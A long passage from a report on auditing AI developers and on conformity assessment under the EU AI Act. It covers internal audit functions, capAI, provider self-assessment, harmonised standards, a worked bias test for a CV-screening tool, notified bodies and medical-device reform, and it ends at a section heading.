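At an AI company, internal auditors might find that the researchers who test a model for dangerous capabilities are the same people who want to release it. They could then attend discussions of the test results and challenge interpretations that seem too favourable. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Several developers have promised to pause work on a model if their safeguards are inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett also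 suggests that employees could take concerns to the auditors, although internal auditors do not typically receive such reports.

The evidence that internal audit works comes from other industries, where researchers have associated it with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention. This evidence is suggestive, but well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors in the first place. Schuett could not draw on evidence from frontier developers because none appeared to have an internal audit function.

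Internal audit can fail because senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper. The auditors also need to understand both auditing and AI, and few people do. Schuett does not think these problems outweigh the benefits, but recommends using external auditors as well.

### Four choices for a frontier developer

Schuett left open how a developer would set up the function. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, December 2025) compares options for its scope, sourcing, frequency and access to information. The question had become more practical by then, because the EU code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance. Gomez and colleagues reason from auditing standards and examples, not from a trial at an AI company.

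Auditors can examine the model, the technical systems around it, or the company's decision-making. An audit of the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, such as whether its safeguards block harmful answers. But it is the most expensive kind, it can delay a release, and its findings go out of date as soon as users discover new ways around the safeguards. Auditing the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, requires skills many IT auditors already have, but it can show only whether the company would notice a successful attack, not how often attacks succeed.

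Auditing governance is cheapest, and its results stay valid longest because companies rarely change who may approve a release. But a governance audit alone can be badly misleading. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident-response policies but had not patched a known vulnerability.

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or do both. Its own auditors know the company and can work with sensitive material inside its security systems, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". Auditors who come from the safety teams may also have to audit controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly, and it looks more independent unless it also sells the company consulting services. However, it is harder to give an outside firm access to secrets.

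Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. Their example is Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report, but it relied mainly on Anthropic's answers about a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects the company's secrets, but an outside review is less independent if the reviewer has to take the central facts from the company.

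High-risk areas of a business are usually audited once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three releases could pass between annual audits. More frequent audits would take time from the engineers and safety staff who are supposed to reduce the risks. They therefore propose auditing governance annually, and auditing the riskiest areas more often after a serious incident or an unexpected gain in capability. A limited review of an urgent problem outside the audit plan takes six to eight weeks. Software can also check some controls continuously, but someone then has to audit the software.

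**Access to information.** Auditors need organisation charts and board minutes to plan their work, and these carry little security risk. They use written procedures to learn how a control should operate. To check whether staff follow the procedures, they need interviews and incident records, which are more sensitive. Some audits also require system logs, or even the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. A thief who obtained the weights could use the model without any of the company's safeguards.

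Companies can reduce this last risk by letting auditors work only in a secure environment, for a limited time and under monitoring. If even that is too dangerous, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state openly that they can give only limited assurance. This seems right, and it would also discourage a company from withholding evidence and then presenting the audit as complete.

### What developers have adopted

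Judging by their published policies, developers do little to audit their own systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on the involvement of internal audit. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10%, and Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 25%.

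Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its framework is subject to "independent internal audit" under the company's general governance rules. But it was unclear whether the auditors would assess the AI risks or only check that staff had followed the procedures.

These scores measure what companies promise in their AI safety frameworks. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Amazon and Meta presumably have auditors. A score of zero means only that their frameworks give those auditors no role.

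Several developers had other internal checks, but these belonged to the first or second line. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed evidence and advised the company's leaders, who could also decide without the group. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approved certain training and deployment decisions, so the officer couldn't also audit them independently.

Some of the frameworks have since changed. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* lists 2026 versions for both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so those two companies' scores may be out of date. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its governance, but a company can lead such a ranking without having an internal audit function. Six companies have promised the White House that they will have internal safety teams,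 but these would not be enough either, unless somebody independent also audits the teams' work.

### capAI: an internal review for the AI Act

For companies that sell high-risk systems, a more immediate reason for an internal review is the AI Act. Floridi, Holweg and colleagues (2022), in *capAI*, designed a procedure to help them prepare when the Act was still a draft. It follows a system from design to retirement, much as SMACTR follows it to launch, and produces three documents:

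| Document | Contents | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|
| Internal review protocol | 40 items to confirm, many with supporting evidence | The company itself, and courts or business partners if necessary |
| Summary datasheet | Provider, purpose and status of the system, and the countries where it is available | The EU database of high-risk systems |
| External scorecard (optional) | Purpose, values, data and governance | Customers and the public |

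The audit relies mainly on the protocol. Nine of its items concern design, including whether the company has assessed the application against its ethical values. Another 22 cover development and evaluation. For example, a data scientist has to report how the model performs on extreme values and on characteristics protected by discrimination law. The last nine cover the period after launch, including how users can complain and what will happen to the data when the company retires the system.

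The protocol assigns each item to a named role, so it should be clear who is accountable if something was left undone. Together with the supporting evidence, this is a real improvement on ALTAI. However, the people in these roles build or run the system. The project manager confirms 15 of the 40 items, the product owner 12, the senior manager responsible for AI seven, and the data scientist six. Floridi and colleagues write that an audit should be independent of day-to-day management, but none of the protocol's four "key actors" is an auditor. A company that wants an independent audit would have to appoint someone else to check the answers.

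Outsiders learn much less from the scorecard. It includes the company's values, whether the system uses protected characteristics, and whom to contact with a complaint. Floridi and colleagues suggest adding a numerical risk score, but none of the four sections requires test results. A customer could therefore learn that a company values fairness without learning how fair its system is.

capAI also differs in purpose from an inspection like the one in Brescia. The experts there turned to a list only after describing the problems in their own words, whereas someone using capAI begins with the list and tries to show that the company has dealt with everything on it. This makes it harder to forget routine matters such as updates and complaints, and easier to compare one system with another.

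It is less suited to finding unexpected problems. The developers in Brescia could have defined their performance criteria, met them and documented the results without discovering that the score ignores collapsed lungs, because the system would have estimated the score correctly. A company could use both methods, starting with the inspection so that its findings can still change the criteria.

Floridi and colleagues wrote that capAI satisfied every requirement of the AI Act's internal control procedure. They worked from the draft Act, whose article numbers and fines have since changed, so a provider should check each item against the current law. Completing the procedure does not give a company an internal audit function. Schuett finds no rules on internal audit in the Act, although Verma and colleagues describe it as a requirement. Annex VI, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity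 Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, assigns verification simply to "the provider".

### Why outsiders distrust internal audits but still need them

Verma and colleagues report that outsiders, including the public, do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely publish the results. Raji and colleagues concede that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that an audit can become a way of managing its reputation. Outsiders' distrust is reasonable if a company announces only its auditors' conclusion.

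Outside auditors can't replace internal ones, because they depend on records that only the company can make. Mökander notes that safety auditors in other industries often struggle to get evidence without the active cooperation of the audited business. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit of a frontier developer as verification by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". Even full access would be of limited use if the developer had kept no records. Verma and colleagues describe AI developers who regard documentation as slow and optional. If a team doesn't record why it excluded certain data, an auditor who arrives two years later may have no way to find out.

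This is a good argument for keeping internal records, but a weaker one for trusting internal conclusions. The company decides what to record, so an outside auditor who relies on the file may miss what the company left out. It helps if the file contains material that outsiders can check, such as the original test results, including the failures, and enough detail to repeat the tests. The design history file that Raji and colleagues propose could serve this purpose. An outside auditor could then start from the records, repeat some of the tests, and interview the engineers about the gaps.

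## Conformity assessment by the provider

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the only review that the AI Act requires before sale is internal control, which the provider carries out alone. In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the whole procedure takes up four short paragraphs. The provider has to:

1. verify that its quality management system complies with Article 17
2. examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15
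3. verify that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring of the system after launch, match the documentation

Article 17 lists 13 things that a quality management system must cover, according to the amended text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They include procedures for design, testing, data management and incident reports, and a statement of which managers and staff are responsible for what. A start-up can have a simpler system than a large company, but its product must meet the same requirements.

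A company can write an excellent description of a development process that its engineers never followed. The check against the documentation is easy to overlook, but it is the only step in Annex VI that requires the provider to compare the description with the actual process.

Annex VI does not say how to do any of this. It doesn't require an auditor from outside the development team, new tests, or a report on the assessment. The engineer who wrote the documentation could also examine it. Internal control may therefore range from something like the independent internal audit that Schuett recommends to a meeting at which the product team agrees that its own documentation is in order.

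If the provider concludes that the system complies, it draws up an EU declaration of conformity, and in doing so takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It affixes the CE marking, which for software can be a digital mark in the interface. It then registers itself and the system in the EU database. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and entries for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database. The provider keeps the documentation for ten years in case an authority asks for it, but nobody outside the company has to read it before the system goes on sale.

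### Which systems take this route

Leaving aside systems covered by product law, providers always use internal control for the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III. For biometric systems, in point 1, they can choose internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards, or the "common specifications" that the European Commission can adopt as a substitute. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, it has to go to a notified body.

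This rule for biometrics does not extend to other systems. The company behind a recruitment tool, for example, assesses it alone whether or not there are any standards, although the task is harder without them. The rule has led to the common mistake of thinking that every provider needs a notified body as long as the standards are missing, and some summaries can give that impression. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026), from a German engineering association, introduces the two procedures as "depending on whether harmonized standards or common specifications were applied", then correctly explains that this matters only for biometrics.

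By December 2026 the Commission had recognised a standard for quality management, but the standards for the system itself were still drafts. Under this condition, the provider of a face recognition system would have to use a notified body if nothing changed before the rules started to apply.

The Commission can also extend outside assessment to the other uses in Annex III. Article 43(6) requires it to consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. VDE writes that the Commission can do this for systems whose providers have not applied standards, but the article contains no such condition.

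### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Articles 8 to 15 use terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative", which providers could interpret in many ways. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these terms into requirements an engineer can follow. A provider that follows such a standard gains a presumption of conformity, so if an authority later doubts that the system complies, the provider does not have to argue from scratch that its methods were good enough.

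The presumption is rebuttable, as the blogger adamleonsmith explains in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, so an authority can still show that a particular system falls short. The European Ombudsman's description of such manufacturers as "automatically deemed compliant" is therefore slightly too strong. Publication alone gives a standard no legal effect. The European Commission first reviews whether the published standard accurately reflects the law, and only then cites it, according to its *General FAQ*.

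One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed this process. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the Commission's decision on it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other standards were less advanced. The table combines the status report in Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with the list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Both sources date from July. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft.

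| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | In the Official Journal since October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission in July; consultation due in September |
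| Quality and governance of datasets | prEN 18284 | With the Commission in July; consultation due in September |
| Transparency; human oversight | prEN 18229-2; prEN 18229-3 | In development in July 2026 |

Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). They also said they would check every draft before its public consultation, which presumably explains why the drafts on bias and datasets were with the Commission.

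CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the public consultation on EN 18286 closed at the beginning of 2026. The standard reached the Official Journal about nine months later. If the other standards take roughly as long, those on risk management, cybersecurity and logging would be ready in the spring of 2027. The one on bias might arrive only a few months before December 2027, when the rules for recruitment tools start to apply. That would leave companies very little time to change a product they had already designed.

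EN 18286 helps providers meet the quality management requirements in Article 17, but following it doesn't show that a particular product is accurate or fair. The law is also inconsistent about whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the chapter on high-risk systems, while Article 17 is in Section 3. The amended Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections, so lawmakers probably meant to include quality management.

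Following ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was available long before EN 18286, doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The AI Office indicated in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, as adamleonsmith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. If none exists, Article 17 requires the provider to write down what other means it will use to meet each requirement. The provider could work from the European drafts, or from an international document such as ISO/IEC TS 12791 on unwanted bias, and explain why the chosen method suits its product. This is legal, but the provider must then make the whole case for compliance itself.

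The Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards are either late or deal poorly with fundamental rights, and no suitable standard is likely to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. Like the standards, these specifications give a presumption of conformity. They are harder to depart from than a standard, because a provider that does so must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

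### A CV-screening tool

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores the applicants and shortlists those with the highest scores. Annex III names systems that filter job applications and evaluate candidates, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) points out in its appendix on hiring. The tool also profiles people, so the exception for minor tasks does not apply. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, under the draft guidelines the company could not escape the rules merely by stating in its terms of sale that customers must not use the tool for hiring.

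Article 8 tells the company to apply the requirements in light of the tool's purpose and the state of the art. The others are more specific:

| Article | What the company has to show | An issue for this tool |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | It has identified and reduced the risks, and what remains is acceptable | Employers may reject everyone with a low score without reading the CVs |
| 10 Data governance | The data suit the purpose and place of use, and someone has examined them for bias | Past hiring decisions in the data may have favoured men |
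| 11 Technical documentation | The file was complete before launch and is up to date | The file has to describe the current version of the model |
| 12 Record-keeping | The tool records events automatically | Someone may need to trace why an applicant received a low score |
| 13 Information for deployers | Employers can interpret the scores and know their limits | The tool may work worse for some occupations |
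| 14 Human oversight | People can understand, override and stop the tool | Recruiters may trust the ranking too much |
| 15 Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Performance is appropriate and consistent | Applicants may hide text in a CV to raise their score |

If the company trained and tested the tool on data from the setting where customers will use it, Article 42 presumes that the data meet Article 10's requirement to take account of that setting. A company that trained its tool on German CVs could not rely on this presumption when selling the tool to employers in Spain.

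Under data protection law, a provider that decides how and why to process personal data may also need a separate data protection impact assessment, as Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou (2025) point out in *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act*. For the CV tool, the company could need one for its training data, while the employer would usually be responsible for its own applicants' data.

### Is a ratio of 0.67 acceptable?

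Before launch, the company tests the tool on applications from 200 women and 200 men. The tool shortlists 60 of the women and 90 of the men:

- women: 60 / 200 = 30%
- men: 90 / 200 = 45%
- ratio: 30% / 45% = 0.67

Women are thus two-thirds as likely as men to reach the shortlist. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a gap at least this large would appear in only about one test in 500 if the tool's underlying rates were equal. If the tool had shortlisted six of 20 women and nine of 20 men, the ratio would be the same but could easily be due to chance. The ratio is therefore not very informative without the number of applicants.

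Several articles of the EU AI Act require the company to address possible bias in its recruitment tool. Article 9 requires it to identify risks to fundamental rights, which include equal treatment, and to test the tool against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Article 10 requires it to examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. Under Article 13, the instructions for employers must describe the tool's performance for specific groups "when appropriate", and this seems clearly appropriate here. If the tool continues to learn from recruiters' choices, Article 15 also requires the company to limit feedback loops, in which biased results become the data for later decisions.

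Article 10 deals with datasets rather than shortlists. *It's complicated* (2025) therefore concludes that the usual measures of fairness in a system's outputs do not apply directly to Article 10. The ratio of 0.67 is better understood as a sign that the data may be flawed. The result itself fits more naturally under the risk assessment and tests in Article 9.

To find the cause of bias, the provider has to examine each stage of the process. If the part that reads CVs miscounts years of experience after a career break, for example, retraining the scoring model would not solve the problem. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a checklist for providers that covers bias testing in CV reading, scoring and final screening. It also covers components from other companies, and jobs or groups of applicants with little data.

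The company does not need special permission to compare women and men, because EU data protection law treats sex as ordinary personal data. Data on ethnic origin and health have stronger protection. The Act lets providers use such sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The July 2026 amendment moved these conditions from Article 10 to a new Article 4a.

The Act does not specify whether 0.67 is acceptable. In the United States, employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The CV tool would fail this test. It shortlists 45% of men, so it would have to shortlist at least 72 women to pass. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hypothetical provider who adopts the 80% threshold in Europe. The paper argues that the person overseeing the system for the employer would not have to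 accept this threshold and would have to consider EU discrimination law, which has so far relied more on context than on statistics.

A single pass mark would be hard to write because there are several reasonable measures of fairness. Deman (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, distinguishes statistical parity, which compares the rates at which groups receive a positive result, from equalised odds, which compares how often the system is right and wrong about each group. The same shortlist can fail one and pass the other. Suppose that 100 of the men and 40 of the women were qualified for the job, and that the tool shortlisted 70% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in both groups:

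| | Qualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, shortlisted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90 of 200 |
| Women | 28 of 40 | 32 of 160 | 60 of 200 |

If the company now claims that its tool treats equally qualified people equally, that defence depends on who labelled the applicants as qualified. If the labels come from employers' past decisions, and those employers underestimated women, the tool has learned their mistake and the test will not reveal it. The company would need another source for the labels, such as new assessments by people who can't see the applicants' names or sex.

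The future standard on bias may help with the method, but it seems unlikely to supply a number. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, the standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". This suggests that providers and deployers will still decide much of what counts as unwanted.

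So the company has to choose its own measure and threshold and justify them in the documentation before it sees the results. If it sets the threshold at 0.6, its tool passes. Article 9 requires a threshold that is appropriate for recruitment, and an authority could object that 0.6 is not, but only if it examines the file. A pass would not settle whether the tool discriminates unlawfully. Deman argues that the Act regulates bias as a technical problem and leaves the legal judgment to existing discrimination law. An employer could therefore buy a tool that had passed its conformity assessment, use it as instructed, and still lose a discrimination case.

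### When the provider has to repeat the assessment

The provider needs a new conformity assessment only after a "substantial modification", not after every software update. A substantial modification is a change that either affects the system's compliance and was not planned for in the original assessment, or alters the system's intended purpose. The duty applies even if the modified system stays with its current customer.

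Correcting a spelling mistake in the CV tool's interface would not count. Replacing the scoring model with another company's language model very probably would, because the old evidence on accuracy and bias would no longer describe the product. Selling the tool to help employers decide whom to promote would very probably count too, even with no change to the code, because the company assessed it for recruitment. An employer that makes such a change on its own initiative may become the provider and take on the provider's duties.

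When a system keeps learning after launch, the Act does not require a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. Without this exemption, such systems would need repeated reassessment. If the company plans to let the tool learn from new hiring decisions and documents how its performance may change, the expected changes do not trigger a new assessment.

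This is sensible, but it gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can. The provider also makes the first judgment on whether a modification is substantial. The European Commission's *Article 96* obliges the Commission to publish guidelines on substantial modification, and the Commission included them in its plans for 2026, according to the European Office of Cyprus's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The guidelines would be most useful if they specified how precisely providers must describe a planned change and ruled out descriptions as vague as "We will improve the model regularly".

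### The dispute over self-assessment

The Commission's first draft of the Act, in April 2021, already left the assessment of most stand-alone systems to their providers. Two months later, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee data protection in the EU, opposed this in a joint opinion. They wanted a third party to assess high-risk AI systems as a general rule. They argued that nobody yet fully understood the risks, and that outside assessment would increase legal certainty and public confidence.

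Legislators explained in Recital 125 why they kept self-assessment. They accepted that the complexity and risks of these systems made third-party assessment important, but professional certifiers had experience in product safety, and the risks here were of a different kind. An engineer who tests lifts may not know how to tell whether a credit score is unfair. The recital therefore limits third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase", with biometrics as the exception among stand-alone systems.

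The shortage of qualified assessors is a serious reason to let providers assess their own systems. If the law had required a notified body for every system in Annex III, providers might have waited years for an appointment, or received certificates from people who did not understand the product. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have also objected to leaving outside assessment to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

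Still, self-assessment leaves a lot to one company. The provider of the CV tool chooses the measure of fairness, sets the threshold, runs the test, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the declaration. Each decision might be defensible, but the same commercial interest affects all of them. A detailed standard would restrict the company's choices somewhat, so the delay to the standards weakens the case for self-assessment.

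The exception for biometrics makes the legislators' position harder to defend. If a face recognition company needs an outside check when there are no standards, because it would otherwise have to interpret the law by itself, the same reasoning seems to apply to a company that screens CVs. If notified bodies have too little capacity, giving biometric systems priority is reasonable as a temporary arrangement, but it doesn't show that self-assessment is adequate for the other uses.

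Article 43(6) allows the Commission to change the arrangement gradually by applying the notified-body procedure "or parts thereof" to other uses. It could, for instance, require an outsider to check the technical documentation of recruitment tools without fully reviewing the company's quality management. It must first consider how effective internal control has been. The evidence will be hard to collect, because providers keep their files to themselves unless an authority asks for them. The Commission will probably learn whether self-assessment works only if national authorities request many of those files and repeat some of the tests, including for systems nobody has complained about.

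## Conformity assessment by a notified body

A provider that can't use internal control has to pay a notified body to assess its system before sale. For stand-alone systems, the body follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation, and it keeps checking on the provider after issuing a certificate.

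While there are no harmonised standards for face recognition systems, a company that sells one to football stadiums for spotting banned fans, for example, needs a notified body to assess it.

### The procedure in Annex VII

The company makes two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the face recognition system itself. The first contains the written procedures that Article 17 requires, a list of the AI systems they cover, and the technical documentation for each system. The company can choose its notified body, but in each application it has to declare that it has not made the same application to another body. This makes it harder to try several bodies and keep the most favourable answer.

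The body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons. If the company later wants to change the approved procedures or add another AI system to the list, it must tell the body, which decides whether a reassessment is necessary.

The body also examines the technical documentation. It can get full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its task, if necessary through a remote connection, so it doesn't have to trust the company's description of them. For face recognition, it would probably want to check how well the data represent people of different ages and skin colours.

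If the documentation leaves a question open, the body can ask for more evidence or more tests. Suppose the company reports that its system wrongly identifies one visitor in 10,000 as a banned fan. In a stadium with 40,000 visitors, about four innocent people would be wrongly identified per match. This overall rate doesn't show whether most of them belong to one ethnic group, so the body could require separate results for each group. If the company's tests are still not good enough, the body has to carry out suitable tests itself.

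A notified body may request access to the trained model, including its parameters, only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking the system, and it must give reasons for the request. A company that wanted to keep its model private could therefore keep arguing that one more test would be enough. Trade secret and intellectual property law also continues to apply.

If the system complies, the body issues a certificate, which may set conditions. The company still signs the EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, adding the notified body's identification number. If the system doesn't comply, the body must refuse the certificate and explain why in detail. When the fault is in the training data, the company must retrain the model before it can apply again. Retraining can cost far more than correcting a document, so companies probably fear this kind of refusal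 most.

Article 44 of the Act limits certificates to four years for the systems in Annex III and to five years for AI in products covered by EU product law. The notified body can extend a certificate more than once, each time by up to the same limit, but only after a reassessment.

The provider has to tell the notified body about any planned change that could affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. The notified body decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider makes the first judgment about such changes.

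Finally, the body periodically audits the company to check that it still follows its approved procedures. The body can visit the premises where the company designs and tests its systems, and it can retest certified systems. Annex VII sets no interval for the audits, so a body could in principle leave long gaps between them.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body, consider this surveillance essential. A system that keeps learning may get worse after launch, and a single inspection can't establish how a hard-to-interpret system will behave. They therefore want someone to keep checking how the provider deals with unexpected behaviour. Internal control requires only one assessment of quality management, by the provider itself.

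### Which systems need a notified body

| System | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system, standards and specifications missing or not fully applied | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions | A public authority, if the provider uses Annex VII |
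| Other uses in Annex III | The provider |
| AI in a product such as a medical device or a toy | Whoever the product's own law requires, with extra conditions if the manufacturer wants to do it alone |

These biometric systems identify people remotely, sort them into categories, or recognise their emotions. Companies that sell them to private customers can choose any notified body designated for such systems.

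If the police, an immigration or asylum authority, or an EU institution will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead (Zenner, 2024). For police and migration systems, this is a data protection authority or another authority that meets similar conditions of independence. For EU institutions, it is the European Data Protection Supervisor.

This avoids making a private firm depend on a police supplier for its fees. But the authority that approves a system before launch must also check it afterwards, and it may be slow to find fault with its own decision. It also needs people who can test a biometric system, although it may receive very few applications to practise on.

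### Assessments for the AI Office

The July 2026 amendment added another exception. Under Article 75(1e), the AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of high-risk systems it supervises. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf.

This new task probably concerns few systems. The AI Office supervises two kinds of AI systems. The first kind is built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same corporate group, though systems related to products under EU product law are excluded, as are several others, such as those for critical infrastructure. The second kind is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Biometric systems are the only stand-alone ones that need outside assessment, so the typical case would be an emotion recognition system that a developer has built on its own language model,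 or face recognition within a large social network.

In such a case, the provider applies to the Commission. The provider seems to lose its choice of notified body, since the Commission entrusts the work and can withdraw it at once from a body that performs it badly, though the European Union's amending regulation doesn't explicitly remove that choice. A notified body that wants more work would then have to satisfy the Commission as well as the company it assesses. But the provider still pays the notified body directly.

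### AI in medical devices and other products

If an AI system is part of a medical device, a toy, a lift or another product listed in Section A of Annex I, the manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems become part of that assessment, which avoids a separate second one. Most of Annex VII also becomes part of it, including the assessment of quality management, the access to data and models, the tests and the periodic audits.

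Product law also takes priority if a system falls into both categories. An emotion recognition system that needs outside assessment as a medical device would follow the device procedure, even though emotion recognition is also listed in Annex III.

The amended Article 43(3) is better than both the original and the Commission's proposal for changing it. Originally, the notified body had to examine the AI system's data and tests, but it assessed quality management only if the law covering the product required it. Under some product laws, a body examines a design or individual products without auditing how the manufacturer works.

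The Commission proposed adding the assessment of quality management but dropping the rules on data, tests and access to the model. Jacobs and colleagues pointed out that under this proposal, nobody would have had to test the AI itself in products assessed only through the manufacturer's quality system. BSI (2026), a British certification group that includes notified bodies, asked lawmakers to restore the rules. The final text contains both the quality management assessment and the rules on data, tests and access to the model.

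Notified bodies already designated under product law may assess high-risk AI in the products it covers before they are designated under the AI Act. An authority must have checked them against certain of the Act's requirements on independence and competence when they were designated under product law. They have to apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

It is not clear how long existing bodies may continue. Article 43(3) sets only the deadline for applying, but Recital 18 describes a power lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026. Read strictly, the recital would end this power six months before 2 August 2028, when the rules for AI in products start to apply and manufacturers will need these bodies. It would make more sense to let a body that has applied by the deadline continue until the authority decides, and the wording of the article leaves room for this.

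An AI safety component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess certain products themselves if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended article, they keep this option for products that contain high-risk AI, provided they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

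A manufacturer that has followed the standards for toys can normally assess a toy robot without a notified body. If the robot has an AI system that stops its motor when a child's fingers get too close, the manufacturer also needs the standards on risk management, data, human oversight and so on, most of which were still drafts in 2026. Without them it has to go to a notified body, even though under the same article the AI component alone is no reason to require one. The two rules are compatible because the lack of standards is what rules out self-assessment.

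This also helps to settle an older dispute about which products are high-risk. The Act's condition is that the product "is required to undergo" outside assessment. Taken literally, this condition would exempt a manufacturer from the high-risk rules if it avoided outside assessment by following standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue against this reading because it would make the condition about AI standards pointless. Recital 20 of the amending regulation supports their argument, since it refers to high-risk AI in products that manufacturers assess by relying on standards.

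Jacobs and colleagues also found a worrying gap in this condition. Most custom-made medical devices are exempt from outside assessment, even in classes where other devices need it. An AI safety component in an exempt device therefore falls outside the high-risk rules, even though device law treats the device as risky.

The manufacturer's duties under the AI Act may also become lighter. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that certain requirements of the Act can be limited for those products.

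### The plan to move medical devices

Medical devices are still part of this arrangement, but the Commission has tried to take them out. It published a reform of medical device law on 16 December 2025. Medical Device Network reports that the reform would remove AI devices from the AI Act's scope and have notified bodies evaluate them entirely under device law. In practice, this would mean moving the device regulations to Section B of Annex I, whose products are mostly outside the AI Act's direct reach.

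In July 2026, lawmakers moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A. The wider reform of device law is a separate proposal that was still under discussion in the autumn. Trevino wrote in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* in September 2026 that the time to influence it would run out that season. Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, so medical devices could still move to Section B.

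Manufacturers might not notice much difference. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, explains that the AI Act's requirements would have reappeared among the safety requirements of device law. Hospitals and patients might notice more, because device law has no concept of a "deployer", as the German Medical Association (2026) objects. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a hospital that uses a high-risk system must, among other things, assign people to oversee it, monitor it and report incidents. If medical devices leave the Act and nobody adds these duties to device law, the hospital will no longer have them.

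The reform would also end the five-year limit on device certificates. Taylor (2026) reports in *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance* that the Commission wants to replace this limit with periodic reviews that depend on the risk. If devices stayed under the AI Act and lawmakers didn't adjust Article 44, a manufacturer might have a device certificate with no end date and still have to renew the AI part every five years.

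TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from the German association of testing organisations, warns that the member states' version of the reform would leave safety gaps by reducing independent checks. The association's members sell these checks and would lose business, but that doesn't make the warning wrong.

### How a body is designated

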